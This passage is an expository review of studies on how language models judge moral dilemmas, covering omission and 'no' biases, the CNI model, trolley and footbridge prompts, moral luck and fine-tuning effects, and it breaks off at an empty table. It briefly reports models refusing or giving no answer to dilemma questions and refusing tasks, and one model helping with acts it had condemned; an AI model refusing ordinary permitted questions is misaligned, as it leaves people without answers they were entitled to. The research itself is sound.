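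It takes some care to tell a preference for inaction from a preference for "no." In 404 Media's example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call instead of helping? Anyone who says "no" to both has contradicted themselves, but they haven't shown omission bias, because doing nothing means staying on the call under either wording. To detect omission bias, the situation itself has to change. Suppose you are already sitting with your roommate and the call is about to start. Doing nothing now means helping. With two situations and two wordings, there are four questions:

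| Situation | Question | Judge who wants to help | Judge who prefers inaction | Judge who prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

The judge who prefers inaction does nothing in all four cases and says "no" in two of them. The judge who prefers "no" says it in all four but does nothing in only two, because saying "no" to staying means leaving. The judge who wants to help does nothing in two cases and says "no" in two. A researcher who asks all four questions can therefore measure each bias separately.

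A researcher who asks only the two "leave" questions can't, because both biases produce "no" twice. That is how Lee and colleagues built their mirrored pairs. In the deer story, telling the friend to go ahead and stopping him are both "yes." Their results show a combined lean towards inaction and "no," and they have no human answers to compare it with. They do cover newer models, though:

| Model | "No" in both versions (%) | "Yes" in both versions (%) | Same outcome preferred in both (%) |
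|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

If a model were merely careless, it should contradict itself by answering "no" twice about as often as by answering "yes" twice. When Claude, DeepSeek and GLM contradict themselves, they almost always answer "no" twice, while Grok and GPT-4o answer "yes" twice slightly more often. Cheung and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the size of a model's lean toward one answer depends on the stories and prompts as well as on the model. The figures for these five models come from the 218 pairs that Lee and colleagues selected as difficult. On a random sample of all their pairs, the same models answered "no" twice only 7.5 percent of the time on average.

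Within a model family, larger models showed less of this lean. The share of double "no" answers fell from 55 to 30 percent between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and from 49 to 11 percent between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Whether a model reasons before or after giving an answer also affects its choice. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on their eight main models, which answered "no" in both versions 30 percent of the time when they answered directly. Thinking step by step before answering reduced this to 14 percent, and stating a moral principle first reduced it to 21 percent. Giving a tentative answer first raised it to 40 percent when the models then argued against that answer, and to 57 percent when they then imagined the reversed situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that models commit to inaction early and then produce reasons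 for it.

Both of the helpful prompts also had drawbacks. Step-by-step thinking raised the share of double "yes" answers from 6 to 14 percent, so some of the models' contradictions only changed from double "no" to double "yes". Asking for a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's double "no" answers from 49 to 90 percent.

### What the lean towards "no" consists of

The lean towards "no" isn't specific to morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models tend to agree with whatever a question says, as people do in surveys. The models it tested instead leaned towards "no," whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

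Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested three possible causes of the lean toward "no." A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" picks a particular word, picks the option printed last, and rejects what the question proposes. To separate these, Huang varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose," which option came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment covered twenty published dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials.

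The table shows three models answering without extended reasoning. The first column is the sum of the next two, apart from rounding, and a model that always answered "no" would score −1 in it. The last column comes from the questions with neutral labels, and a positive figure there means the model tended to answer "yes" regardless of what was asked.

| Model | Overall lean | Due to the word | Due to the position | Affirming, with neutral labels |
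|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models tended to choose the word "no" and the last option, but they had no tendency to reject proposals as such. GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased in ordinary yes-or-no questions, but it strongly tended to affirm when the answers had neutral labels. Some bias towards the word "no" probably offset this tendency in the yes-or-no format. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to affirm. Newer models therefore can't be assumed to have the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025, and some have the opposite bias.

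Reasoning substantially reduced some models' leans. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall lean 0.70 points closer to zero, and all of Claude Opus 5's leans were small at maximum reasoning. At its highest setting, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred a particular word, though it no longer preferred a particular position.

Huang also found that the biases appear mainly in dilemmas where a model has no clear preference. A model that strongly favors one course answers consistently however the question is asked. Average bias therefore depends on how many dilemmas in a set leave the model undecided, which is probably why Lee and colleagues found so much more bias in their difficult pairs.

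The simplest remedy is to stop offering answer options. Huang had models write in their own words what they would do, and used two other models to classify the choice in each answer. Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of about 23,000 answers, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same answer. The results also correlated well with ratings on numerical scales (median 0.87 across model settings). Free answers remove the attraction to "no," but not omission bias, because a model can still prefer doing nothing. No published study seems to have measured omission bias in the models of late 2026 while both removing the "no" bias and asking people the same questions.

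### Norms, consequences and inaction

The usual test of whether someone cares more about rules or results is a sacrificial dilemma, in which killing one person saves several. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains why the answers are hard to interpret. People with strong psychopathic traits approve of such killings more often than others do, probably because they mind the killing less rather than because they care more about the people saved. The dilemma can't distinguish these explanations, because choosing the better result always means breaking the rule. That choice also always requires acting, so someone who refuses may object to killing or may just prefer to do nothing.

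The CNI model, which Gawronski and four colleagues introduced in 2017, separates these possibilities. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction. Estimating all three requires four versions of each story. In one story, a hospital director in a developing country is treating a foreign student who has a contagious virus and an immune deficiency. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a medication that will kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, she will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment. A norm requires saving her, but doing so may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does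 more good than harm.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't determine the answer, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. These steps give a formula for the chance of acting in each version. The last column uses C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

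| Norm | Benefits of acting | Chance of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Exceed costs | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.44 |
| Forbids the act | Below costs | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.14 |
| Requires the act | Exceed costs | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.79 |
| Requires the act | Below costs | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 0.49 |

For example, someone chooses an action that breaks a norm and leads to a worse result only if neither consequences nor norms decide the choice and they then happen to prefer acting. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.14.

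The formulas also give the weights of consequences and norms. Making the benefits exceed the costs raises the chance of acting by C, here 0.30, whichever norm applies. Changing the norm from forbidding the act to requiring it raises that chance by (1−C)N, here 0.35. The norm's weight is smaller than N because N applies only to answers that consequences have not already decided. The two weights are therefore almost equal, even though N is 0.5 and C is 0.3.

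The order of the steps is also a matter of interpretation. *CAN Algorithm* proposes another model, in which people consider norms and consequences at the same time and follow the stronger one. Its equations look different but can produce the same four probabilities. If 65 percent of answers follow either the norm or the consequences, 54 percent of those follow the norm, and the other 35 percent of answers favor action 40 percent of the time, the chances of acting are again 0.44, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.49. We therefore can't tell from answers to the four versions whether people consider consequences before norms.

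Two features of the model limit what it can show about act type and outcome. It defines "consequences" as what the person deciding can expect, not what actually happens. The deed also changes along with the norm. In the virus story, the director gives a medication in one pair of versions and lifts a quarantine in the other, so N measures the contrast between two different deeds. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) critiques the model at greater length.

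Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, applied the model to three open models. They used twelve stories in four versions each and asked every question ten times. The table shows how often each model accepted the act, in percent, and the resulting parameters:

| Model | Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | Forbidden, benefits below costs | Required, benefits exceed costs | Required, benefits below costs | C | N | I |
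|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 8 | 75 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67 | 58 | 75 | 92 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence all three models, while consequences hardly do. They also conclude that Qwen and Llama tend toward inaction and DeepSeek R1 toward action. Qwen never accepted a forbidden act, while DeepSeek R1 accepted most of them, even when the harm exceeded the benefits.

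The finding about consequences is weaker. At a temperature of zero, the ten repetitions gave nearly identical answers, and almost every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of stories out of twelve. The study therefore has closer to 12 independent observations per cell than 120, and its confidence intervals are much too narrow. DeepSeek R1's C of zero also combines two opposite differences. When the benefits were greater, the model accepted one more act out of twelve if the norm forbade it, and two fewer if the norm required it. With so few stories, these differences could easily be due to chance.

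Wu and Deng had no human participants, so their study can't show whether the models differ from people. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* allows a rough comparison. Its sample of people with and without internet addiction had values of 0.12 for C, 0.25 for N and 0.45 for I. These people also gave consequences little weight. Changing the norm moved their answers by about 22 percentage points, close to DeepSeek R1's 21 but far below Qwen's 50 and Llama's 58. They slightly preferred action, less so than DeepSeek R1, while Qwen and Llama strongly preferred inaction. But the human value for I is an unreliable basis for comparison. Gawronski and Ng report that when American volunteers repeated such a test after a month, their two scores correlated at only 0.41 for I, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N.

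Another reason to doubt the models' inaction scores is that accepting the act always means answering "yes" in the virus story and in Wu and Deng's experiment. A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would therefore get a high I. Qwen's I of 1.00 could reflect this tendency or a preference for inaction. Adding reversed questions, such as "Would you refuse to give the medication?", would separate the two.

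### The switch and the push

In the two best-known sacrificial dilemmas, an action kills one person and saves five. The dilemmas differ mainly in the type of act. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge stops the trolley and kills him.

Some psychologists think people become more utilitarian when they deliberate, meaning more willing to do whatever saves the most lives. *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) reported a similar shift in OpenAI's models, which gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers to both dilemmas as their logical abilities grew. The paper mainly compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early model that reasons before answering.

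Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by a request to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. Himmelreich also reversed the order of "Yes or No," described the scenario instead of naming it, or asked whether the act was "morally permissible" instead of whether "I" should do it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers out of 100 for each prompt:

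| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Scenario described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
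| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

The trolley result did not hold when the prompt changed. GPT-4o rarely said "yes" to the original prompt, but in 69 percent of cases it refused or gave no clear answer. Once the prompt described the scenario, it always pulled the lever. GPT-4o mini, which also answers without reasoning first, always pulled it even with the original prompt.

The footbridge result partly held up. When the prompt described the scenario, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, often recommended pushing the man, and the other two models never did. But with the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86 percent of the time and o3 55 percent, and when they answered, they said "no" more often than "yes." GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, gave pushing the highest score when the question was about permissibility.

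"Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, although Himmelreich treats the prompts as different wordings of the same one. Someone can consistently think that an act is allowed without recommending it. GPT-4o mini's jump from 0 to 92 percent may partly reflect this difference, although Himmelreich also found that the model said "yes" to a trolley prompt in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings. The difference between the questions doesn't affect the conclusion about the trolley, because the prompt that described the scenario still asked "Should I?"

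Subtracting the footbridge answers from the trolley answers gives a rough weight for the type of act. When the prompts described the scenarios, replacing the lever with a push reduced "yes" answers by 100 points for the two models without reasoning (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. When the prompts asked about permissibility, the drops were 99 points for GPT-4o, 88 for o3, 47 for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-4o mini. Because the order of the models changes with the wording, the figures don't support a general claim about reasoning. However, all four models objected more to the push than to the lever under every prompt, which fits the human reluctance to use personal force that Nie and colleagues measured.

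Refusals can distort such comparisons, and researchers handle them differently. Himmelreich counted them separately, while *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet again whenever they refused, telling them to choose one of the options. Asking again fills the gaps in the data, but it changes the prompt only for the questions a model first refused to answer.

The date of a test can also affect a model's answers. Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5 percent. Differences of that size between two models may therefore have nothing to do with their moral views. All four models are also old by late-2026 standards.

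### Lies, rules and harmless taboos

Most of this research is about killing and letting die, but most everyday wrongs are of other kinds, such as lying or breaking a rule. A person can violate the text of a rule or its purpose. Suppose a café has a "No dogs" sign because the owner wants the room to be quiet. A guest with a sleeping dog violates the text but not the purpose, while a guest with a screeching parrot does the reverse. Adding a noisy dog, which violates both, and a silent parrot, which violates neither, completes a factorial design that researchers can use to measure how much weight a judge gives to text and purpose.

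In 2023, Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments on four models. The experiments included tests of deception and of a rule's text against its purpose. Across all eight, the models tended to exaggerate the effects that people show, as they did with the chairman's side effect. Almeida and colleagues attribute part of this to the models' answers varying less than people's, which inflates Cohen's d but not weights measured in scale points. How well the models matched people also varied by experiment, so a good match on deception would not show that a model treats rules as people do.

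Some newer evidence about lying comes from Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady that has no human comparison. According to The Decoder, it gives models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models score whether each response puts duty or results first. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. Models of the same generation can therefore differ greatly in how they treat a lie. These refusals show less than ratings would about how much weight a model gives to lying, because the dilemmas also differ in many other ways.

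In nearly all of these stories, the act also threatens to harm someone, so it is hard to tell how much of the judgment is about the act itself. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* avoids this problem by using acts that harm nobody but break a strong taboo, such as eating one's dead dog. Psychologists have long used such stories because many people insist that the acts are wrong even when they can't name anyone who suffers, a response known as "moral dumbfounding."

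In Study 1, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged the acts much as people do, but condemned them slightly less and were slightly less in favor of someone preventing them. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. People's ratings show the same pattern. A second study found that GPT-5 would often help with acts it had condemned.

The result suggests that models can judge an act wrong without attributing any harm to it. It doesn't show that anything like disgust causes the judgment, since nobody varied how bothersome an act was while keeping the rest of the story fixed. The ratings of bother and wrongness may both come from what the models have learned about how people react to taboos, especially since such stories are well known in psychology. New taboo stories, each paired with an equally harmless ordinary act, would give a better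 estimate of how much weight models give to the taboo itself.

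## What models do with outcomes

Sally and John, like Cushman's Hal and Peter, drive home equally drunk. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John gets home safely. People tend to judge drivers like Sally more harshly, and psychologists disagree about what causes this outcome effect. The cause also matters when testing language models, because a model that rates Sally as more blameworthy may be responding to her bad luck or inferring that she drove worse than John.

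### Why luck changes people's judgments

One of the main stories in *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) is about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. She returns to find him drowned in the unlucky version and still standing where she left him in the lucky one. In one experiment, 566 people each read one version and answered a question about either wrongness or punishment. On average, they rated the wrongness of the mother's behavior 6.00 out of 7 in the unlucky version and 5.17 in the lucky one. The average punishment ratings were 4.60 and 3.15, respectively.

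People's ratings of what the mother knew and believed about the danger hardly differed between the versions. But they put the probability of an accident at 59 percent when the boy drowned and 47 percent when he didn't, and they agreed more strongly that the unlucky mother should have expected an accident. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more likely once it has happened, could explain this pattern.

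Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined this explanation in more detail. In their story, a strawberry farmer called Ms. Russel houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour that nobody saw coming floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Participants answered six questions:

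- How likely was a flood this year?
- Did Ms. Russel have good reasons to believe that there would be none?
- Was she aware of a substantial risk (recklessness)?
- Should she have been aware of one (negligence)?
- How much blame does she deserve?
- How much punishment does she deserve?

Among 169 people, those who read the bad ending judged her more harshly on all six measures. The difference was about 1.3 points for blame and 2.0 for punishment on seven-point scales. A statistical analysis suggested that the ending affected blame by changing how good people thought her reasons were and how negligent they thought she was. These judgments explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, so people seem to punish partly for the result itself.

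In another version, an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5 percent. Readers of the two endings no longer differed significantly in how they rated probability, recklessness or negligence, and the effects on blame and punishment shrank by about half. This fits the hindsight account, though more than half of the participants still put the probability above 5 percent.

*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) puts more emphasis on carelessness. Stories about accidents often leave out whether the person took care. According to Nobes and colleagues, readers then assume carelessness, and they assume more of it when the result is worse. In a 2022 study of accidents, *They should have known better* (Nobes and Martin), people who were told nothing about an agent's level of care and people who were told she had been careless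 thought her equally negligent.

This could change how we read some older results. In Cushman's welding experiment, participants aren't told whether Jenny took precautions, and they may infer from a burned hand that she didn't. On Yasawa, the Fijian island where people judge accidents harshly, one story was about a man who trips at a party and hits a seated guest in the face. The islanders may have blamed him for being clumsy rather than for the bruise.

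The direct evidence is mixed. Nobes and colleagues used a story about a man called Garmess, who hears noises in his house and kills someone he takes for an intruder. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Garmess has either a gun or a baseball bat, and earlier participants had considered the bat less negligent. Among 300 people, neither the weapon nor the victim's identity made much difference, but those who thought Garmess more negligent judged him much more harshly. That correlation is weaker evidence than an effect of the weapon would have been, because people may call Garmess negligent because they already condemn him. In a second experiment, with 241 people and larger contrasts, the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

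In both accounts, a bad result makes the agent seem more negligent, which leads to blame. The accounts differ mainly in whether they treat that impression of negligence as a mistake. They also fit different stories. Readers of Jenny's story have to guess what she did, while readers of Ms. Russel's story know which precaution she skipped and have to guess how large the risk was.

### Seeing both endings at once

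The effect shrinks when people judge both cases together. In another experiment by Kneer and Machery, 95 people read about both mothers. 89 percent rated the two mothers' behavior as equally wrong and 87 percent blamed them equally, but only 64 percent gave them the same punishment. When 84 people rated both farmers in the flood story, the effect fell from a Cohen's d of 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment and from 0.70 to 0.49 for blame.

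The likely reason is that a reader of both stories can see that the conduct and the risk were the same. Someone who reads only about the drowning has to estimate the risk from a case that ended badly. Even a reminder that things could have gone differently reduces the effect of the outcome. When Kneer and Skoczeń described both possible endings before telling people which one had happened, the effect on punishment fell from 1.22 to 0.44.

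Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that when people see only one case, the outcome's effects on their judgments of probability, negligence and blame are errors, since most people don't stand by them when they see both cases. But a careful reasoner could show the same pattern. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the danger of baths and starts by treating every probability of drowning from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. By the usual rules of probability, this reader should estimate the risk at 67 percent after one drowning, 33 percent after one safe return, and 50 percent for each case after learning of both. The difference disappears although the reader has made no mistake. The smaller effects with paired cases therefore show that people draw an inference from the result, but not that the inference is wrong.

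### The flood story on four models

Almeida and colleagues gave the flood story to the same four 2023 models that judged Knobe's chairman. In their Study 5, each model first read the story without an ending, estimated the probability of a flood and rated Ms. Russel's reasons for expecting none. The researchers then sent back the question and the model's answer, added one of the endings and asked all six questions. They ran this procedure 100 times with each model. GPT-4 gave 99 usable sets of answers, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28.

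The estimates made before the ending serve as a check, because every run was the same up to that point. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, these estimates did not differ significantly between the runs that later had a flood and those that didn't. After the ending, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 judged Ms. Russel significantly more harshly on all six questions if the river had flooded. They also rated the flood as more probable, although the text they were responding to included their own earlier estimates.

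Kneer and Skoczeń had used the same procedure with 175 people and found that the largest effect was 0.83, for punishment. The significant effects in the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The table compares people with Claude 2.1, which showed the largest effect of any model. The points column uses a seven-point scale for every question, including the one about probability.

| Question | People, difference in points | People, Cohen's d | Claude 2.1, Cohen's d |
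|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.70 | 0.57 | at least 1.43 |
| Reasons to expect no flood (reversed) | 0.77 | 0.49 | 5.97 |
| Recklessness | 0.22 | 0.12 | 5.21 |
| Negligence | 0.77 | 0.46 | 5.77 |
| Blame | 1.01 | 0.56 | 4.47 |
| Punishment | 1.35 | 0.83 | 2.86 |

Measured by d, Claude's effect on blame is eight times as large as people's, partly because the models' answers were more uniform. Their average standard deviation was 0.88 points, compared with 1.62 for people. If a model with that average spread shifted its ratings by as many points as people did, its d would be about 1.8 times theirs. People's d of 0.83 for punishment would then become about 1.5, which is larger than the smallest significant effect in the models.

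Almeida and colleagues show the models' average ratings only in a graph, so the differences in points have to be estimated. If the spread of Claude's ratings was average for the models, its difference was about 2.5 points for punishment (1.35 for people) and 3.9 points for blame (1.0 for people). These figures are rough because the spread surely varied between models and questions. But Claude's difference for blame could be as small as one point only if its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which would require roughly nineteen out of twenty answers to each ending to be identical. That is possible for a model from 2023, but it would be unusual even among these four.

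Another test in the paper, which doesn't depend on Cohen's d, compared the effect of the ending in scale points. This effect differed significantly among the five judges (people and the four models) on each of the six questions. So the models didn't merely give more uniform answers, but one or two models that differed a lot could account for the result. Overall, the evidence suggests that at least some 2023 models reacted more strongly to luck than people did. It doesn't support the enormous ratios that come from comparing d values directly.

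Gemini Pro's ratings of probability and of Ms. Russel's reasons differed strongly between the endings, with effects of 3.00 and 2.70, but its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment did not differ significantly. This could mean that Gemini ignored luck when it assigned blame, but 72 of 100 runs were missing, so the sample may have been too small or the model may not have handled the task properly.

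Llama 2's estimates already differed between the two groups before the ending appeared, with an effect of 0.60. The ending can't have caused this difference directly. But Almeida and colleagues had to discard 46 runs, and if a flood in the ending made unusable answers more likely in certain runs, the remaining groups would no longer match. The difference could also be due to chance. Llama 2's later ratings differed much more than its early estimates did, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it does make the effect's size uncertain.

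### Both farmers in one prompt

In Study 6, the models read about two farmers, one for each ending of the story, and rated both. GPT-4 gave 99 usable sets of answers, Llama 2 gave 90, Claude 2.1 gave 86 and Gemini Pro gave 27. The four models' ratings now followed different patterns.

GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. It rated the probability of a flood at 50 percent for both farmers in every run, and the ending had no significant effect on its ratings of recklessness, negligence or the quality of the farmers' reasons. It still assigned significantly more blame and punishment to the unlucky farmer. Gemini Pro's answers did not differ significantly between the two farmers on any of the six questions.

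Claude 2.1's effects on recklessness, negligence and the farmers' reasons fell to between 1.73 and 1.92, and its effect on probability almost disappeared. But its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37, and on punishment from 2.86 to 5.62. Llama 2's effects grew on every question except the farmers' reasons. For people, seeing both farmers reduced the effects on blame and punishment. More uniform answers could again explain part of the increase in the models.

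Another weakness of the comparison is that Study 5 included estimates before the ending and Study 6 did not, so the studies differed in two ways. In people, asking for estimates first reduced the effects slightly, but not reliably. A cleaner test would include the early estimates in both studies or neither.

Overall correlations with people's ratings were high in Study 6, from 0.82 for Llama 2 to 0.96 for GPT-4. Gemini Pro reached 0.95 even though the ending had no significant effect on its ratings. A model can reach a high correlation just by rating some of the six questions higher than others, as people do.

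These four models are three years old, so their results don't show how current systems behave. A researcher who repeats the test on a newer model should write new stories and add versions that state the risk and the precautions. If the outcome effect disappears in those versions, the model was probably inferring risk or carelessness from the outcome. If it remains, the outcome itself affects the model's judgment.

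### Consequences known in advance

The flood comes after Ms. Russel's decision, and she can't know about it when she decides. A judge can also react to consequences that the agent can foresee, which is a different kind of sensitivity. Someone may think it is right to kill a kidnapper to save his hostages, because of the lives at stake, and still think that Sally and John deserve equal blame.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests how much foreseen consequences matter in choices between following and breaking a rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Another version adds that killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang." The researchers added such clauses to 269 dilemmas. They also wrote versions with vivid suffering, such as the hostages' screams, and versions that replaced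 strangers with family or friends. They asked 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose, and collected 60 answers per version across different question formats and both orders of the options.

For comparison, 132 people answered questions about 20 of the dilemmas and saw only one version of each. The clause about consequences raised their share of rule-breaking choices from 57 to 65 percent. The table shows the average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points. The figures for models are averages over each company's models on 108 dilemmas.

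| Judge | Consequences stated | Suffering described | Someone close affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| OpenAI models | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic models | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek models | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Meta models | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen models | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral models | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

On average, stating the consequences moved models about as much as it moved people, or somewhat more. The other two columns show a clearer difference. People reacted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while each company's average model in the table reacted most to stated consequences. The instructions may have contributed, because they told people to follow their first intuition. The human sample was also small, mostly European and mostly under 35.

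Even when a model's average reaction is similar to people's, its reactions to individual stories can be very different. Across the 20 dilemmas, the shifts caused by stated consequences correlated with people's shifts at 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and −0.12 for GPT-4.1. With so few dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Only three of the 22 models exceeded that, all small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

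The most extreme difference appeared in a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text added that a ban would prevent harm, people became moderately more willing to impose one, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. This was only one story, and mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also produced complete reversals in it, so the models may have been easy to sway on that question whatever the added text was about.

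Every added clause gave a reason to break the rule, and the experiment did not test an irrelevant clause of the same length. Some of the shift may therefore come from adding text that favors one option rather than from the consequences that text describes. The hostage clause also mentions further crimes, which the original doesn't, so it may raise the stakes as well as spell them out.

Reasoning before answering made little difference to how far stated consequences shifted GPT-5.1's answers: 5.3 points without reasoning and 6.2 with it. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, reasoning reduced the shift from 17.5 points to 11.6. How strongly a model followed rules in the original dilemmas also did little to predict how far it would shift, so a model that usually obeys the rule can be just as sensitive to stated consequences as one that often breaks it.

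In some dilemmas, changing the details shifted people's judgments a lot but barely affected the models'. One example is a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. People became much more willing to disobey when the dilemma stated the consequences, described the suffering or put someone close at risk, but these changes had little effect on the models. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions also makes them defer to orders inside a story, but they didn't test this by comparing models before and after such training.

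## How training changes the weights

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of mostly human text. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Some developers publish both versions, so researchers can give the same stories to each. If the base model shows a bias, the bias probably comes from human text. If only the fine-tuned model shows it, fine-tuning either created the bias or brought it out.

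The comparison is hard because base models continue text and often don't answer questions properly. A base model asked for a number from 0 to 10 may write one that has little to do with the story. Random answers hide a bias, so a base model can look unbiased just because it is bad at the task. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) left base models out for this reason.

The format of the prompt can also create a false difference between base and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models are trained on a chat format that base models lack, so researchers who want identical prompts have to give both versions plain text. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much more likely models were to choose a rule-breaking option when playing a character than when judging one. In plain text, with nothing to gain from breaking the rule, the base model of OLMo 3 7B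 was 2.4 percentage points more likely to choose that option when playing the character. An early fine-tuned version was 1.9 points less likely to do so in plain text but 3.3 points more likely in its own chat format, so the apparent reversal after training came from the prompt format.

A positive control, a question with an obvious right response, can show whether a near-zero result is meaningful. Reblitz-Richardson ordered each fine-tuned model to break the rule and checked that the measure registered a large change. For judgments of intent, a researcher could use a story about a deliberate poisoning and a story about a pure accident. If a base model rates the first as intentional and the second as unintentional, its answers to subtler stories are more trustworthy.

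### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025, revised 2026) applies the comparison to the Knobe effect. It uses 80 stories from an earlier study of people, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

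The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a follow-up added smaller and larger models. Each version of each model rated every story 283 times, matching the number of people in the earlier study. The temperature varied at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to make the answers more diverse. Raimondi and colleagues defined the Knobe effect as the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones:

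| Model | Base, bad | Base, good | Base, gap | Fine-tuned, bad | Fine-tuned, good | Fine-tuned, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
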